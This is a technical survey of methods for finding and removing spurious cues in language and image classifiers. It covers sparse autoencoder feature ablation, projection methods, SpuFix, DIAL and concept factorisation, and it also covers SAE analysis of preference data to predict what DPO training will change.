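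A feature can also detect a cue without influencing the output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on text generated by fixed grammars. One SAE feature was active only on adjectives. They held it at different positive and negative values while the model generated sentences, but the share of adjectives hardly changed. The models had only two layers, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Still, it is a reason to choose features by their effect on the classifier and not just by what activates them.

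### Why retraining did not bring gender back

The SHIFT classifier did not go back to relying on gender when Marks and colleagues retrained it on the biased set. Ablating features in early layers probably helped, but retraining can be safe even if some of the cue remains.

The earlier calculation for Spanish and code shows why. Let u be the shift in the average activation vector for women and v the shift for nurses, with −u for men and −v for professors. A probe trained on the biased set gives a male nurse a score of |v|² − |u|², which is negative, and therefore wrong, if the gender shift is longer than the profession shift. If ablation leaves 44% of u, retraining gives a score of |v|² − 0.19|u|². The probe then classifies him correctly unless the gender shift was originally more than 2.3 times as long as the profession shift. The results with deleted words showed that professors and nurses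 are easy to tell apart without gender, so the remaining gender shift was unlikely to outweigh the profession shift.

In a harder task, retraining could restore the shortcut, because the intended property might be weaker than even 44% of the cue. The calculation also assumes that noise is about equal in all directions. If the trace lies in a direction with very little noise, the classifier can give it a large weight and rely on it despite its small size.

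The retrained classifier's predictions match gender 52% of the time, which measures how much the classifier uses gender but not how much gender information remains in the activations. Training a new gender probe on the ablated activations of a balanced set would test directly for what remains. If the probe's accuracy were well above 50%, the activations would still contain gender information that another classifier could use.

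### Losing part of the task

Ablation also removes task information that lies along the cue's direction. If the cosine between the task and cue directions is c, ablating the cue leaves √(1 − c²) of the task direction's magnitude, which is 87% when c is 0.5 and 44% when c is 0.9.

In practice, an SAE feature may mix a cue with the task, because the two often occur together in ordinary text too. If most of the nurses in an SAE's training data are women, the SAE may learn a nurse feature with a female component. Keeping that feature leaves some gender information in the activations, and ablating it removes some of the evidence for the profession. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), correlated features are a particular problem for SAEs with small dictionaries. A larger dictionary may separate them better, but it also tends to split the cue across more features.

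Ablating more features does not solve both problems at once. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B dictionary, the SCR score rose to 0.41 at 50 features and fell to 0.30 at 500. It probably fell because ablation removed task information and because the threshold no longer fit. Retraining can correct the threshold but not restore the lost information.

### Removing a cue with labelled examples

Someone who has labels for the cue can find its direction without an SAE. The simplest method takes the average activation vector of the examples with the cue, subtracts the average of the examples without it, and removes the resulting direction d from every vector:

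x′ = x − (x · d / |d|²) d

After this projection, both sets of examples have the same average, so any linear score w · x′ + b also has the same average in both. For a convex loss such as logistic loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. So no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss on these examples than one that gives every input the same score. This guarantee applies only to linear classifiers on the labelled examples. A language model's later layers are nonlinear and could still recover the cue if the projection takes place in an early layer.

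Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), published by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the cue, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this until a new classifier fails to predict the cue. This can remove many directions, along with some other information. LEACE, published by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, makes linear prediction of the cue impossible in one step, with the smallest possible change to the vectors as measured by average squared distance.

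All three methods fail if the labelled examples come from the biased set. In that set, the average female nurse is at u + v and the average male professor is at −u − v, so the difference between the averages reflects profession as much as gender. Removing it would also remove the difference between the professions, and a new linear classifier could learn nothing from that set. The labelled examples have to come from data in which gender and profession vary separately, such as biographies of people in other occupations.

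If such data exist, these methods have a clear advantage over ablation, because they search for the cue's direction itself rather than depending on a feature that happens to lie close to it. Karvonen and colleagues mention INLP and LEACE but say they do not aim to improve on them, so their scores do not show how far SAE ablation falls short of those methods. For steering (changing a language model's behaviour by altering its activations), Chanin cites a 2025 study by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than both the difference in averages and prompting the model.

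Ordinary probes are also better at detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that use a few SAE features with logistic regression on the raw activations. By Chanin's account, the SAE probes did worse when training examples were scarce, when labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. The last case matters most here, because that is when shortcuts cause errors. Chanin also reports similar results on a safety-related detection task from Google DeepMind, whose researchers published them in 2025 together with the decision to give SAE research a lower priority. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced the weak performance of SAE probes on synthetic data in which they made every concept a direction, so the cause is not just that language models represent some concepts in more complicated ways.

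The comparison changes if nobody knows the cue beforehand. A person can label examples for gender only after suspecting that gender might be a problem. An ordinary probe trained on the biased set gives one direction that mixes gender and profession, and nothing in that set separates them. General text includes examples where the two vary separately, so an SAE trained on it can split the same direction into features that a person can inspect individually, as Marks and colleagues did for SHIFT.

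A researcher can use one method to find the cue and another to remove it. After using the features to identify gender as the problem, a researcher could label some biographies from other occupations by gender and remove gender by projection. If such labels are impossible to get, ablating the features may be the only one of the two removal methods available.

### Whether different SAEs find the same features

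The list of candidate cues depends on the SAE, and retraining it produces a different dictionary. Gadgil and colleagues trained each SAE five times with different initial weights. For every feature, they found the highest cosine similarity with any feature from the other four runs, then averaged these values.

| Model | One SAE | One SAE, eight times as large |
|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (one layer) | 0.71 | 0.37 |
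| Pythia-160M | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.58 | 0.27 |

By the formula above, if a direction has a cosine of 0.58 to its closest counterpart, ablating the counterpart instead would leave 81% of the direction's length. These are averages, so some features may recur almost exactly while others have no counterpart. Paulo and Belrose, whom Chanin cites, found that two runs with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features.

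Training settings also affect how well an SAE's reconstructions preserve the model's output. On a simple language of arithmetic expressions, Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checked how often the output was still valid. It was valid 99.9% of the time with TopK SAEs and 33% of the time with SAEs that used a sparsity penalty. When the researchers rescaled the inputs and reconstructions to a standard size, the rate for TopK SAEs dropped to zero.

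The instability also affects how much of a cue ablation removes. For surgeons and psychologists on Pythia-160M, a single SAE had an average SCR score of 0.54 over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.26. Combining eight SAEs by averaging gave 0.71 ± 0.01. A researcher who inspects only one SAE may therefore miss a cue, or remove little of it, because of the random seed. Training several SAEs and comparing their candidate features reduces that risk, but it multiplies the compute needed for training and leaves more features to inspect.

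## Finding and removing background and texture cues in image classifiers

In the biographies, the cue consisted partly of single words, which a researcher can delete. A water background isn't made up of separate units like words, so researchers look for it in the network's activations, usually those of the penultimate layer. The final layer is a linear classifier that uses these activations to compute a score for each class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

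### Inspecting the final layer

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the final layer has 2,048 weights per class, too many for a person to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with a sparse one and left the rest of the network unchanged. They fitted the new weights β with the penalty

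λ Σᵢ [ ½(1 − α)βᵢ² + α|βᵢ| ]

The second term sets most weights to exactly zero. Only about 20 to 30 neurons per class kept a nonzero weight, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Looking only at the ten largest weights per class in the ordinary layer can miss cues that decide many predictions, although it would be easier. The ordinary classifier reached 58.5% accuracy with those ten weights alone and 55.2% with only the others. In the sparse layer, the ten largest weights gave 69.8% and the others 10.8%.

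Wong and colleagues also showed crowdworkers five neurons that a classifier used for an unnamed class and asked which of three images the classifier would score highest for that class. The crowdworkers were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% of the time for the ordinary one. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The same method showed that an attempt to remove a shortcut from a text classifier had reversed it instead. The developers had retrained the classifier to stop treating mentions of religions or nationalities as signs of a toxic comment, but the sparse layer showed that it now used them as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to one toxic sentence lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just below the threshold.

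### Harmful cues in ImageNet

With only 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, one neuron often serves several classes and responds to different things in each. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore combined neurons into components, separately for each class. For class k, they multiplied the activations φ(x) entry by entry with the class's weights:

ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ φ(x)

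These are the contributions of the individual neurons, and they add up to the logit, apart from a constant. The researchers then ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, on the contributions for all training images of the class. If vₗ is one of these directions, 1 is a vector of ones and ψ̄ₖ is the class average, the component adds

αₗ(x) = (1 · vₗ) ((ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ) · vₗ)

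to the logit. One component of the class "hummingbird" corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the class's training images.

Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance in each class and narrowed them down for inspection. For each component, they altered the pixels of a grey image to make αₗ as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class most confidently. If a generated image shows a feeder but no bird, the feeder alone may be enough for the network to predict the class. Generating these images requires a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations (tiny changes to the pixels that alter the prediction), because for an ordinary network the images look like noise.

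A machine learning researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training images with the highest αₗ, and heat maps of the regions that contributed most. The researcher labeled a component spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, all five training images contained the same thing, and the heat maps mostly lay outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

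The researchers confirmed some of these cues with real photographs. They used αₗ to sort nine million images from another collection, then looked for images that contained a cue but not its class. Four networks, three of them trained in the ordinary way, classified feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures contained bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

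Neuhaus and colleagues used such photographs to build a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each of 100 cues. They computed an AUC for each cue. For the feeder, this is the chance that a network assigns a higher hummingbird probability to a photograph of a hummingbird than to one of a feeder. An AUC of 1 means that images of the cue never score higher than images of the class.

Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logit:

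logitₖ − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder has a hummingbird logit of 14 and a bee logit of 11, and the feeder component contributes 5 to the hummingbird logit. SpuFix subtracts the 5, which lowers the hummingbird logit to 9, so the network predicts "bee". This requires no retraining and no new labels for individual images.

To transfer to another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's contributions that has the largest covariance with αₗ over the class's training images, then removes the positive part along that direction. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet for five networks.

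| Network | Accuracy, before | After | Mean AUC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-21k first | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The robust ResNet-50's large gain is partly due to the researchers choosing test images with high αₗ in this network, since αₗ is what SpuFix removes. The other networks are a fairer test. AUC improved for all of them too, but for ViT-B, SpuFix closed only 6% of the gap to a perfect score.

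Pretraining ViT-B on ImageNet-21k raised the AUC much more, from 0.850 to 0.917. This larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, so the network is trained to distinguish them from hummingbirds and koalas. It also contains more images overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra classes.

### A background without its own neurons

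SpuFix relies on components that mostly capture the cue. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) worked with the Waterbirds dataset and found that a background can be hard to isolate even when every training image has a background label and a mask showing which pixels belong to the bird. They trained only a linear classifier, using activations from pretrained networks.

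One study measured how strongly each pixel influenced each neuron's activation, then scored the neuron by subtracting the average influence of the background pixels from that of the bird pixels. The classifier was then trained on only the highest-scoring neurons. Using 100 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A classifier trained on the same number of images, but with equally many land and water backgrounds, reached 82.9%, so most of the gap remained.

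The method did not help with DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. Keeping only the most bird-focused neurons lowered accuracy, probably because each neuron carried information about both bird and background, so removing the others also removed information about the bird.

The label and the background can each be predicted well by a linear classifier, so Darbinyan and colleagues guessed that a linear transformation could separate them. They trained a linear autoencoder that splits the activation vector z into three parts: z_y for the label, z_c for the background and z_n for everything else. Its loss is

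CE(label from z_y) + CE + 10‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 HSIC(z_y, z_c)

CE is the usual classification loss, and ẑ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of z from the three parts. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between two sets of variables, so the last term pushes background information out of z_y. In the original training set, that term would also push out information about the bird, because the label nearly always matches the background. The researchers therefore repeated images from the smaller groups until all four groups were the same size.

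They then trained the classifier on the original training set again, using only z_y. They also ran PCA on z_y and kept the 20 components with the most variance. The encoder has to shrink the directions that carry the background, so most of the remaining variance in z_y should come from the bird. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Input to the linear classifier | Average accuracy | Worst group |
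|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 20 components of all neurons | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| 100 most bird-focused neurons | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| z_y | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| 20 components of z_y | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| All neurons, balanced backgrounds in training | 92.3% | 82.9% |

The last two rows differ by less than the upper bound's uncertainty of ±3.9 points. PCA without the autoencoder made things worse, because the components with the most variance usually contained the background. The separation therefore came from the background labels. Someone with these labels for every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, could also rebalance the data.

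### Muting SAE features with 50 labelled images

An SAE trained on the activations may separate bird from background without background labels. If it does, labels are needed only to identify which features belong to the cue. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, April 2026) presents a repair based on this principle.

They first fine-tuned an ordinary network on the biased data and trained an SAE on its penultimate layer. For a small set of labelled images, they recorded whether each image contained the cue (1) or not (0) and computed the correlation between these values and each feature's activation. They then zeroed the 1% of features with the highest correlations. The network's original final layer took the SAE's reconstruction as input, so the network itself did not change.

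The labelled images come in equal numbers from all four groups, for example 25 from each. Within this set, the background is independent of the bird, so a feature for webbed feet should not correlate with water. The method also works if all the labelled images show one class and half of them contain the cue, because nothing can correlate with a constant label. With 25 images from each of two groups, this takes only 50 labels. In medicine, the repair could then use benign cases alone.

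Besides Waterbirds, Ahsan and colleagues used ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images. Half of the benign lesions in their data appear with a coloured bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. A network that relies on the bandage may therefore miss a cancer that appears with a bandage. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. It also includes deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the final layer on a balanced set, and subsampling, which trains on groups of equal size.

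| Data and network | Unrepaired | Muting, 50 labels | Muting, 100 labels | DFR, 100 labels | Subsampling, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 |

Muting did best in three of the four cases, but both baselines clearly beat it on Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older network. Its advantage also shrinks with more labels. With 200 images per group, DFR about matched muting on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 (83.4% against 83.6%) and beat it by 7 points on skin lesions with AlexNet. This is because retraining can keep improving with more labels after muting has already identified the right features and stopped benefiting from them.

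The test set has only 100 images per group, so the standard error at 83% accuracy is almost 4 points. The lead over DFR on Waterbirds could therefore be chance, but the 41-point gain on skin lesions with ResNet-50 is too large to be.

With so few labels, some features will also correlate with the cue by chance. In 50 images, an unrelated feature's correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, and 1% of unrelated features would have a correlation above 0.33. Muting a few harmless features may do little damage, though. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, accuracy rose sharply as the researchers began muting features, then stayed level until they had muted over 70% of them. They interpret this as a clean separation between cue features and task features, but it could also mean the classifier needs only a small share of the features.

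Because the final layer receives only the reconstruction, any part of the cue in the SAE's error term is also lost. Reconstruction can change the results even without muting. When Darbinyan and colleagues gave their ResNet-50 classifier all three parts of the autoencoder's encoding, worst-group accuracy rose by 6 points, although they had not deliberately removed any part.

### Removing a cue from CLIP by naming it

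Zero-shot classifiers have no training set of their own. One can be built from CLIP, a model first released by OpenAI, whose image encoder and text encoder are trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The classifier compares an image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair" and picks the closest phrase. Any shortcuts in the classifier come from the web images and captions in CLIP's training data.

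Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, repair this classifier with a method called DIAL. It needs no labelled images, but someone has to name the cue, for example "male" and "female". CLIP itself then sorts the images into those with and without it. The attribution score of each feature in a Matryoshka SAE resembles the one that Karvonen and colleagues used for probes:

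S = (z̄_with − z̄_without) × cos(f, e)

Here z̄ is the feature's average activation in each set of images, f is its direction, and e, which replaces the probe's weights, is the vector of the phrase that names the cue. DIAL selects features in order of absolute score, largest first, until they account for a preset share of the total, which is 65% for Waterbirds with the larger CLIP model.

Next, DIAL looks for images that the cue may have misled. It picks those that lie closer to the average of another predicted class than to their own, or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different prediction. Only for these images does it remove the selected directions from the reconstructed vector ê:

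ê − λ Q Qᵀ ê

The columns of Q are orthonormal vectors that span the selected directions, after DIAL drops those that fit the set least well. The parameter λ sets how much to remove. This projection removes everything along those directions, including contributions from features that DIAL did not select. In the researchers' comparison, it worked better than setting the activations to zero. The method chooses its settings by making the repaired images equally similar to the two phrases for the cue, which also requires no labels.

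A variant called DIAL+ does not need the cue's name. It ablates every feature in every image and records which ablations change the prediction. It labels as spurious the features whose ablation does this most often among the suspicious images, and no person checks whether those features are relevant to the task.

The table compares worst-group accuracy in percent for a smaller CLIP model (B/32) and a larger one (L/14). Ideal Words uses no SAE and replaces each class phrase with an average over phrases that combine the class with each value of the cue. TIE shifts each image's vector along a direction computed from text, and one version of it uses a cue label for every image.

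| Method | Waterbirds, B/32 | Waterbirds, L/14 | CelebA, B/32 | CelebA, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 41.4 | 31.9 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Ideal Words | 60.3 | 64.2 | 78.1 | 76.7 |
| TIE with cue labels | 71.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| TIE without cue labels | 61.2 | 61.6 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| DIAL | 52.8 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| DIAL+ | 42.3 | 69.2 | 83.4 | 85.2 |

On CelebA, DIAL was slightly better than every alternative. On Waterbirds, it more than doubled the larger model's worst-group accuracy, but with the smaller model it did worse than Ideal Words, which only rewrites the phrases. Even with the larger model, Ideal Words had higher average accuracy than DIAL (87.7% against 82.6%). DIAL+ barely helped the smaller model. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that "land background" covers too many different things for a short phrase to describe.

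DIAL's gains also varied across three other datasets. On skin lesions, it raised worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 68.4%, while TIE with cue labels reached 65.9%. It gained only 3 points on chest X-rays and 2 on satellite images.

Much of the improvement on Waterbirds came from applying the projection only to suspicious images. With the larger model, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 51.6% when the researchers applied the projection to all images. The unchanged images keep their background information, so the classifier can still benefit from the background when it matches the bird. If suspicious images are hard to identify in new data, the classifier could rely on misleading backgrounds again.

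The results also depended on the choice of SAE. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the larger model was 68.7% with the Matryoshka SAE, 56.0% with a JumpReLU SAE and 41.5% with a TopK variant. Training a Matryoshka SAE on the roughly 4,600 Waterbirds images instead of a large general collection gave 49.3%. For CelebA, which has far more images, this change made little difference.

### Testing whether the cue is a separate concept

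All these repairs assume that some direction corresponds to the cue. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption before removing anything. Its method works on an ordinary trained network and needs a second set of images with class labels but no cue labels.

Instead of an SAE, they use non-negative matrix factorisation. For each class, they cut patches out of the images that the network assigns to it and collect the patches' activations in a matrix A. They then look for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

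A ≈ U Wᵀ

The columns of W are the concepts, and each row of U gives how much of each concept is in one patch. Each class has only ten concepts, so a person can look at all of them, which is harder with the thousands of features in an SAE.

For Waterbirds, the researchers used bird masks to measure how much of each concept's strongest patches was background, and classed a concept as background if the share was at least 85%. They reliably found a background concept when they used ten or more concepts and patches about 50 pixels wide. The strongest patches showed dense vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds.

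The method found no single concept for gender in CelebA. No concept's correlation with gender exceeded 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. The concepts covered lips, eye make-up, foreheads and hair length, each of which gives some information about gender. A patch shows only a small part of a face, so the method splits a cue spread across the whole face into separate concepts.

To find the cue without masks, Vitry and colleagues use the network's errors. A landbird on water still has the features of a landbird, so if the network misclassifies it, the missing evidence is probably the land background. The researchers change the activations a in the direction that lowers the loss L most quickly:

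a′ = a − d ∇L(a)

They then check which concepts the step activates or deactivates. For a given class, E_FN is the share of missed examples in which the step activates a concept, minus the share in which it deactivates the concept. E_FP is the share of images wrongly assigned to the class in which the step deactivates the concept, minus the share in which it activates the concept. The concept's bias score is the average of E_FN and E_FP.

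For example, if vegetation is active in 10% of the missed landbirds before the step and 70% after it, E_FN is 0.6. If it is active in 90% of the waterbirds mistaken for landbirds before the step and 30% after it, E_FP is also 0.6. The score of 0.6 exceeds the researchers' threshold of 0.55, so they would subtract vegetation from the activations of every new image and then rescale the result to its original length.

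The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. As a control, the researchers removed an equal number of randomly chosen concepts. Colored MNIST consists of coloured handwritten digits, and the colour matches the digit in 95% of the biased training set.

| Data | Unrepaired | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
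| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Colored MNIST, biased training | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased training | 88.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |

The gain on Waterbirds is clear, although methods that retrain a larger network using cue labels reach 87–93%. The evidence on CelebA is weaker because the results of random removals varied by ±17.9 points, so a few of them would have done as well as removing the flagged concepts.

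On Colored MNIST, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy, even though those concepts correlated with colour. The researchers suspect that colour and shape share directions in this small network. The method can also harm a network that has no colour shortcut, as the last row shows. In a network trained on unbiased digits, it still flagged one or two concepts on average, and removing them lowered accuracy by 6 points. A stricter threshold of 0.7 would have flagged none.

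The method also depends on the network making errors. If the second set of images has the same correlation as the training data, it contains few landbirds on water, and an accurate network will misclassify few of them.

### Whether modern encoders still rely on the background

In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (June 2026), Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues tried to use Waterbirds to compare SAEs for DINOv2, SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) and a standard vision transformer. They adapted the SCR score, which divides the accuracy an ablation recovers by the accuracy the biased probe had lost. The encoders did not seem to pick up the correlation between bird and background, so the score was noisy and uninformative, and the researchers dropped it.

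The problem is that the denominator of the SCR score, the gap between the oracle's accuracy and the biased probe's, can be small. Suppose the biased probe has an accuracy of 95% on the balanced test set and the oracle 96%. With about 5,800 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. A chance change of 0.3 points in accuracy after ablation would then move the SCR score by 0.3, as much as the total score of many SAEs on the biographies.

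Dhimoila and colleagues do not know why the encoders were unaffected by the correlation. Encoders trained on large, varied datasets may represent differences between the birds more strongly than differences between the backgrounds, so a probe would rely on the bird.

But other results suggest that the background still affects two of the three encoders. Darbinyan and colleagues, who also used DINOv2, significantly improved their linear classifier's worst-group accuracy by separating the bird from the background. Yalavarthi and colleagues tested a larger SigLIP model with text phrases and got 80.9% accuracy on average but only 61.4% in the worst group. DIAL raised worst-group accuracy to 66.2%.

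The disagreement may come partly from the measure. The SCR score uses average accuracy, and waterbirds on land make up about a ninth of the standard test set, so an 18-point drop in accuracy on that group would lower the average by only 2 points. How the classifier is built also matters. A probe learns from thousands of labelled birds, while a zero-shot classifier relies on the vector for a phrase such as "waterbird", which may be close to the vectors for pictures of water.

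Waterbirds can still test a repair, but only on a classifier shown to use the background. Researchers should first report worst-group accuracy without the repair, since a high figure afterward may be due to the encoder. In the experiments described here, this baseline ranged from 20.2% for AlexNet to 67.9% for a fine-tuned ResNet-50. Successful repairs on such networks are also weak evidence about probes on newer encoders, which may have no comparable shortcut to remove.

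Dhimoila and colleagues recommend trying other known or artificial cues, such as those in Colored MNIST. Researchers can control the strength of the correlation in that dataset, but its coloured digits are even less like real photographs than pasted birds are.

### Cues that nobody can see

Vision encoders also pick up cues that no annotator would think to list. Every photograph contains faint traces of the camera and later processing, such as sharpening or JPEG compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that these traces correlate with image content and that encoders learn to use them.

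Among 40 million web images that still had their camera data, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. JPEG settings correlate weakly with the classes in both standard ImageNet (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1) and ImageNet-21k (0.067). Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to traces of these settings, but the two versions differ in many other ways.

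Stojnić and colleagues therefore controlled the correlation themselves. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. Each training image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. As p increased, a linear classifier could more easily predict the JPEG settings from the activations of a ResNet-50 trained on these images. When the correlation was strong, the network became less accurate on ordinary test images but more accurate on test images compressed the same way as its training data. It also encoded more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated.

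Most of the searches described above would probably miss such a cue. The images that most strongly activate a feature for JPEG compression may have nothing visible in common, so an inspector would call the feature uninterpretable or label it by the subject of the images. Bird masks don't help either, because compression affects the bird as much as the background. DIAL would need a phrase that CLIP's text encoder associates with the traces of compression.

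The correlation method of Ahsan and colleagues might work, since the cue's label could come from the image file instead of an annotator. Nobody appears to have tried this with an SAE. Stojnić and colleagues reduced the sensitivity without looking for features. They randomly changed the colours of images, blurred them or turned them grey during training, which weakened the influence of both camera and processing.

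For encoders that were already trained, they added a linear layer and trained it against a classifier that predicted the JPEG settings from the layer's output. They got the labels by recompressing images. In both cases, the encoders remained useful for ordinary tasks, and training the layer against JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to other traces that it wasn't trained to remove. For some tasks, however, the traces are useful. They partly explain why some encoders are good at recognising AI-generated images, so removing them could harm a detector built on such an encoder.

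## Filtering and relabelling training data by feature

A developer who finds a cue before training can change the data or the training objective instead of repairing the model afterwards. Most work that uses SAE features this way concerns preference data, where the label is a person's or language model's choice of one response (y⁺) over another (y⁻) to the same prompt (x).

Developers typically train on preference data after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, is a common method for this second stage. It minimises the average over all pairs of

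−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives response y, π(y|x) is the same probability for the model being trained, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the model stays to the SFT model. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It doesn't depend on why the response was chosen, so if the chosen responses are usually longer as well as more accurate, the model can lower the loss by writing longer answers.

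### What raters reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the differences between the two responses in each preference pair, then used a regression to find which features predict the rater's choice. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, covers six datasets. In each, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal. One such concept was the use of several paragraphs with headers.

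Preferences differ between groups of raters. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users prefer informal answers and jokes, while the annotators of two other datasets tend to reject them. Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A model trained on these votes could learn to refuse less often, even when it should refuse.

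Raters also reward answers for looking helpful when they don't check the substance. For example, an answer with invented links to support organisations looks useful to a rater who doesn't click on them.

### Predicting what DPO will change

In a Goodfire paper, Bhalla and colleagues try to predict such side effects before running DPO. Their main dataset is 259,842 pairs from Dolci, the open preference data used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. They train an SAE with about 65,000 features on Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, so the reader model is the same model that will undergo DPO.

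Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features into 814 clusters whose members tend to be active in the same texts. For each pair of responses, they checked whether each feature in a cluster was active on more than 1% of a response's tokens. A feature scored +1 if only the chosen response passed this threshold, −1 if only the rejected one did, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score u was the average of its features' scores.

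Suppose a cluster contains four features for refusals. In one pair, one feature passes the threshold in both responses, two pass it only in the rejected response, and one passes it in neither. The score is (0 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = −0.5, which means the chosen response shows fewer signs of refusal than the rejected one.

The researchers also sorted the pairs into groups with similar content, using the features' total activity in both responses. This total is the same whichever response the rater chose, so the grouping doesn't already contain the preference they want to test. For each group B and feature cluster, they then computed

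D = (mean of u inside B) − (mean of u outside B)

If the refusal score averages −0.4 in a group about risky fiction and 0.1 elsewhere, D is the difference, −0.5. Comparing with the other pairs corrects for chosen responses being longer throughout the dataset. The researchers used a Welch test, a two-sample test that allows unequal variances, and kept only results with the same sign in both halves of the data. This same-sign check is lenient, since pure noise would pass it half the time.

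A second version of the search starts from the prompts and checks whether chosen and rejected responses differ in a particular way when the prompt is about a particular subject. This separates a preference for refusing dangerous requests from a preference for refusing harmless requests for advice. An average over the whole dataset would combine the two.

To test the predictions, the researchers ran DPO on Dolci and had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after training. For each feature cluster, they compared the difference between chosen and rejected responses in the data with the change in the model's answers. The first version of the search predicted these changes with an R² of 0.9 across clusters. The version that starts from prompts reached 0.58. Many of its prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

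The 0.9 figure therefore describes changes in SAE features on prompts from the training data. It does not mean that the method predicts 90% of new behaviours, or that it predicts how often a behaviour will occur. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a web summary of the paper, claims more broadly that the company can accurately predict which behaviours training will amplify. The predictions and measurements came from the same SAE, so both would miss any change for which it has no feature. Some correlation is also expected, because DPO directly rewards whatever separates chosen from rejected responses.

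Counting how often a subject occurs in the data would probably be a worse guide. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared the content of OLMo's training data with directions that its method detected in the fine-tuned model. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the data, but none of the detected directions concerned politics. The paper suggests that including a subject in the data may not be enough to change behaviour, although its method could also have missed a change. Training on preference data does little to make a model write more about a subject that appears equally in both responses.

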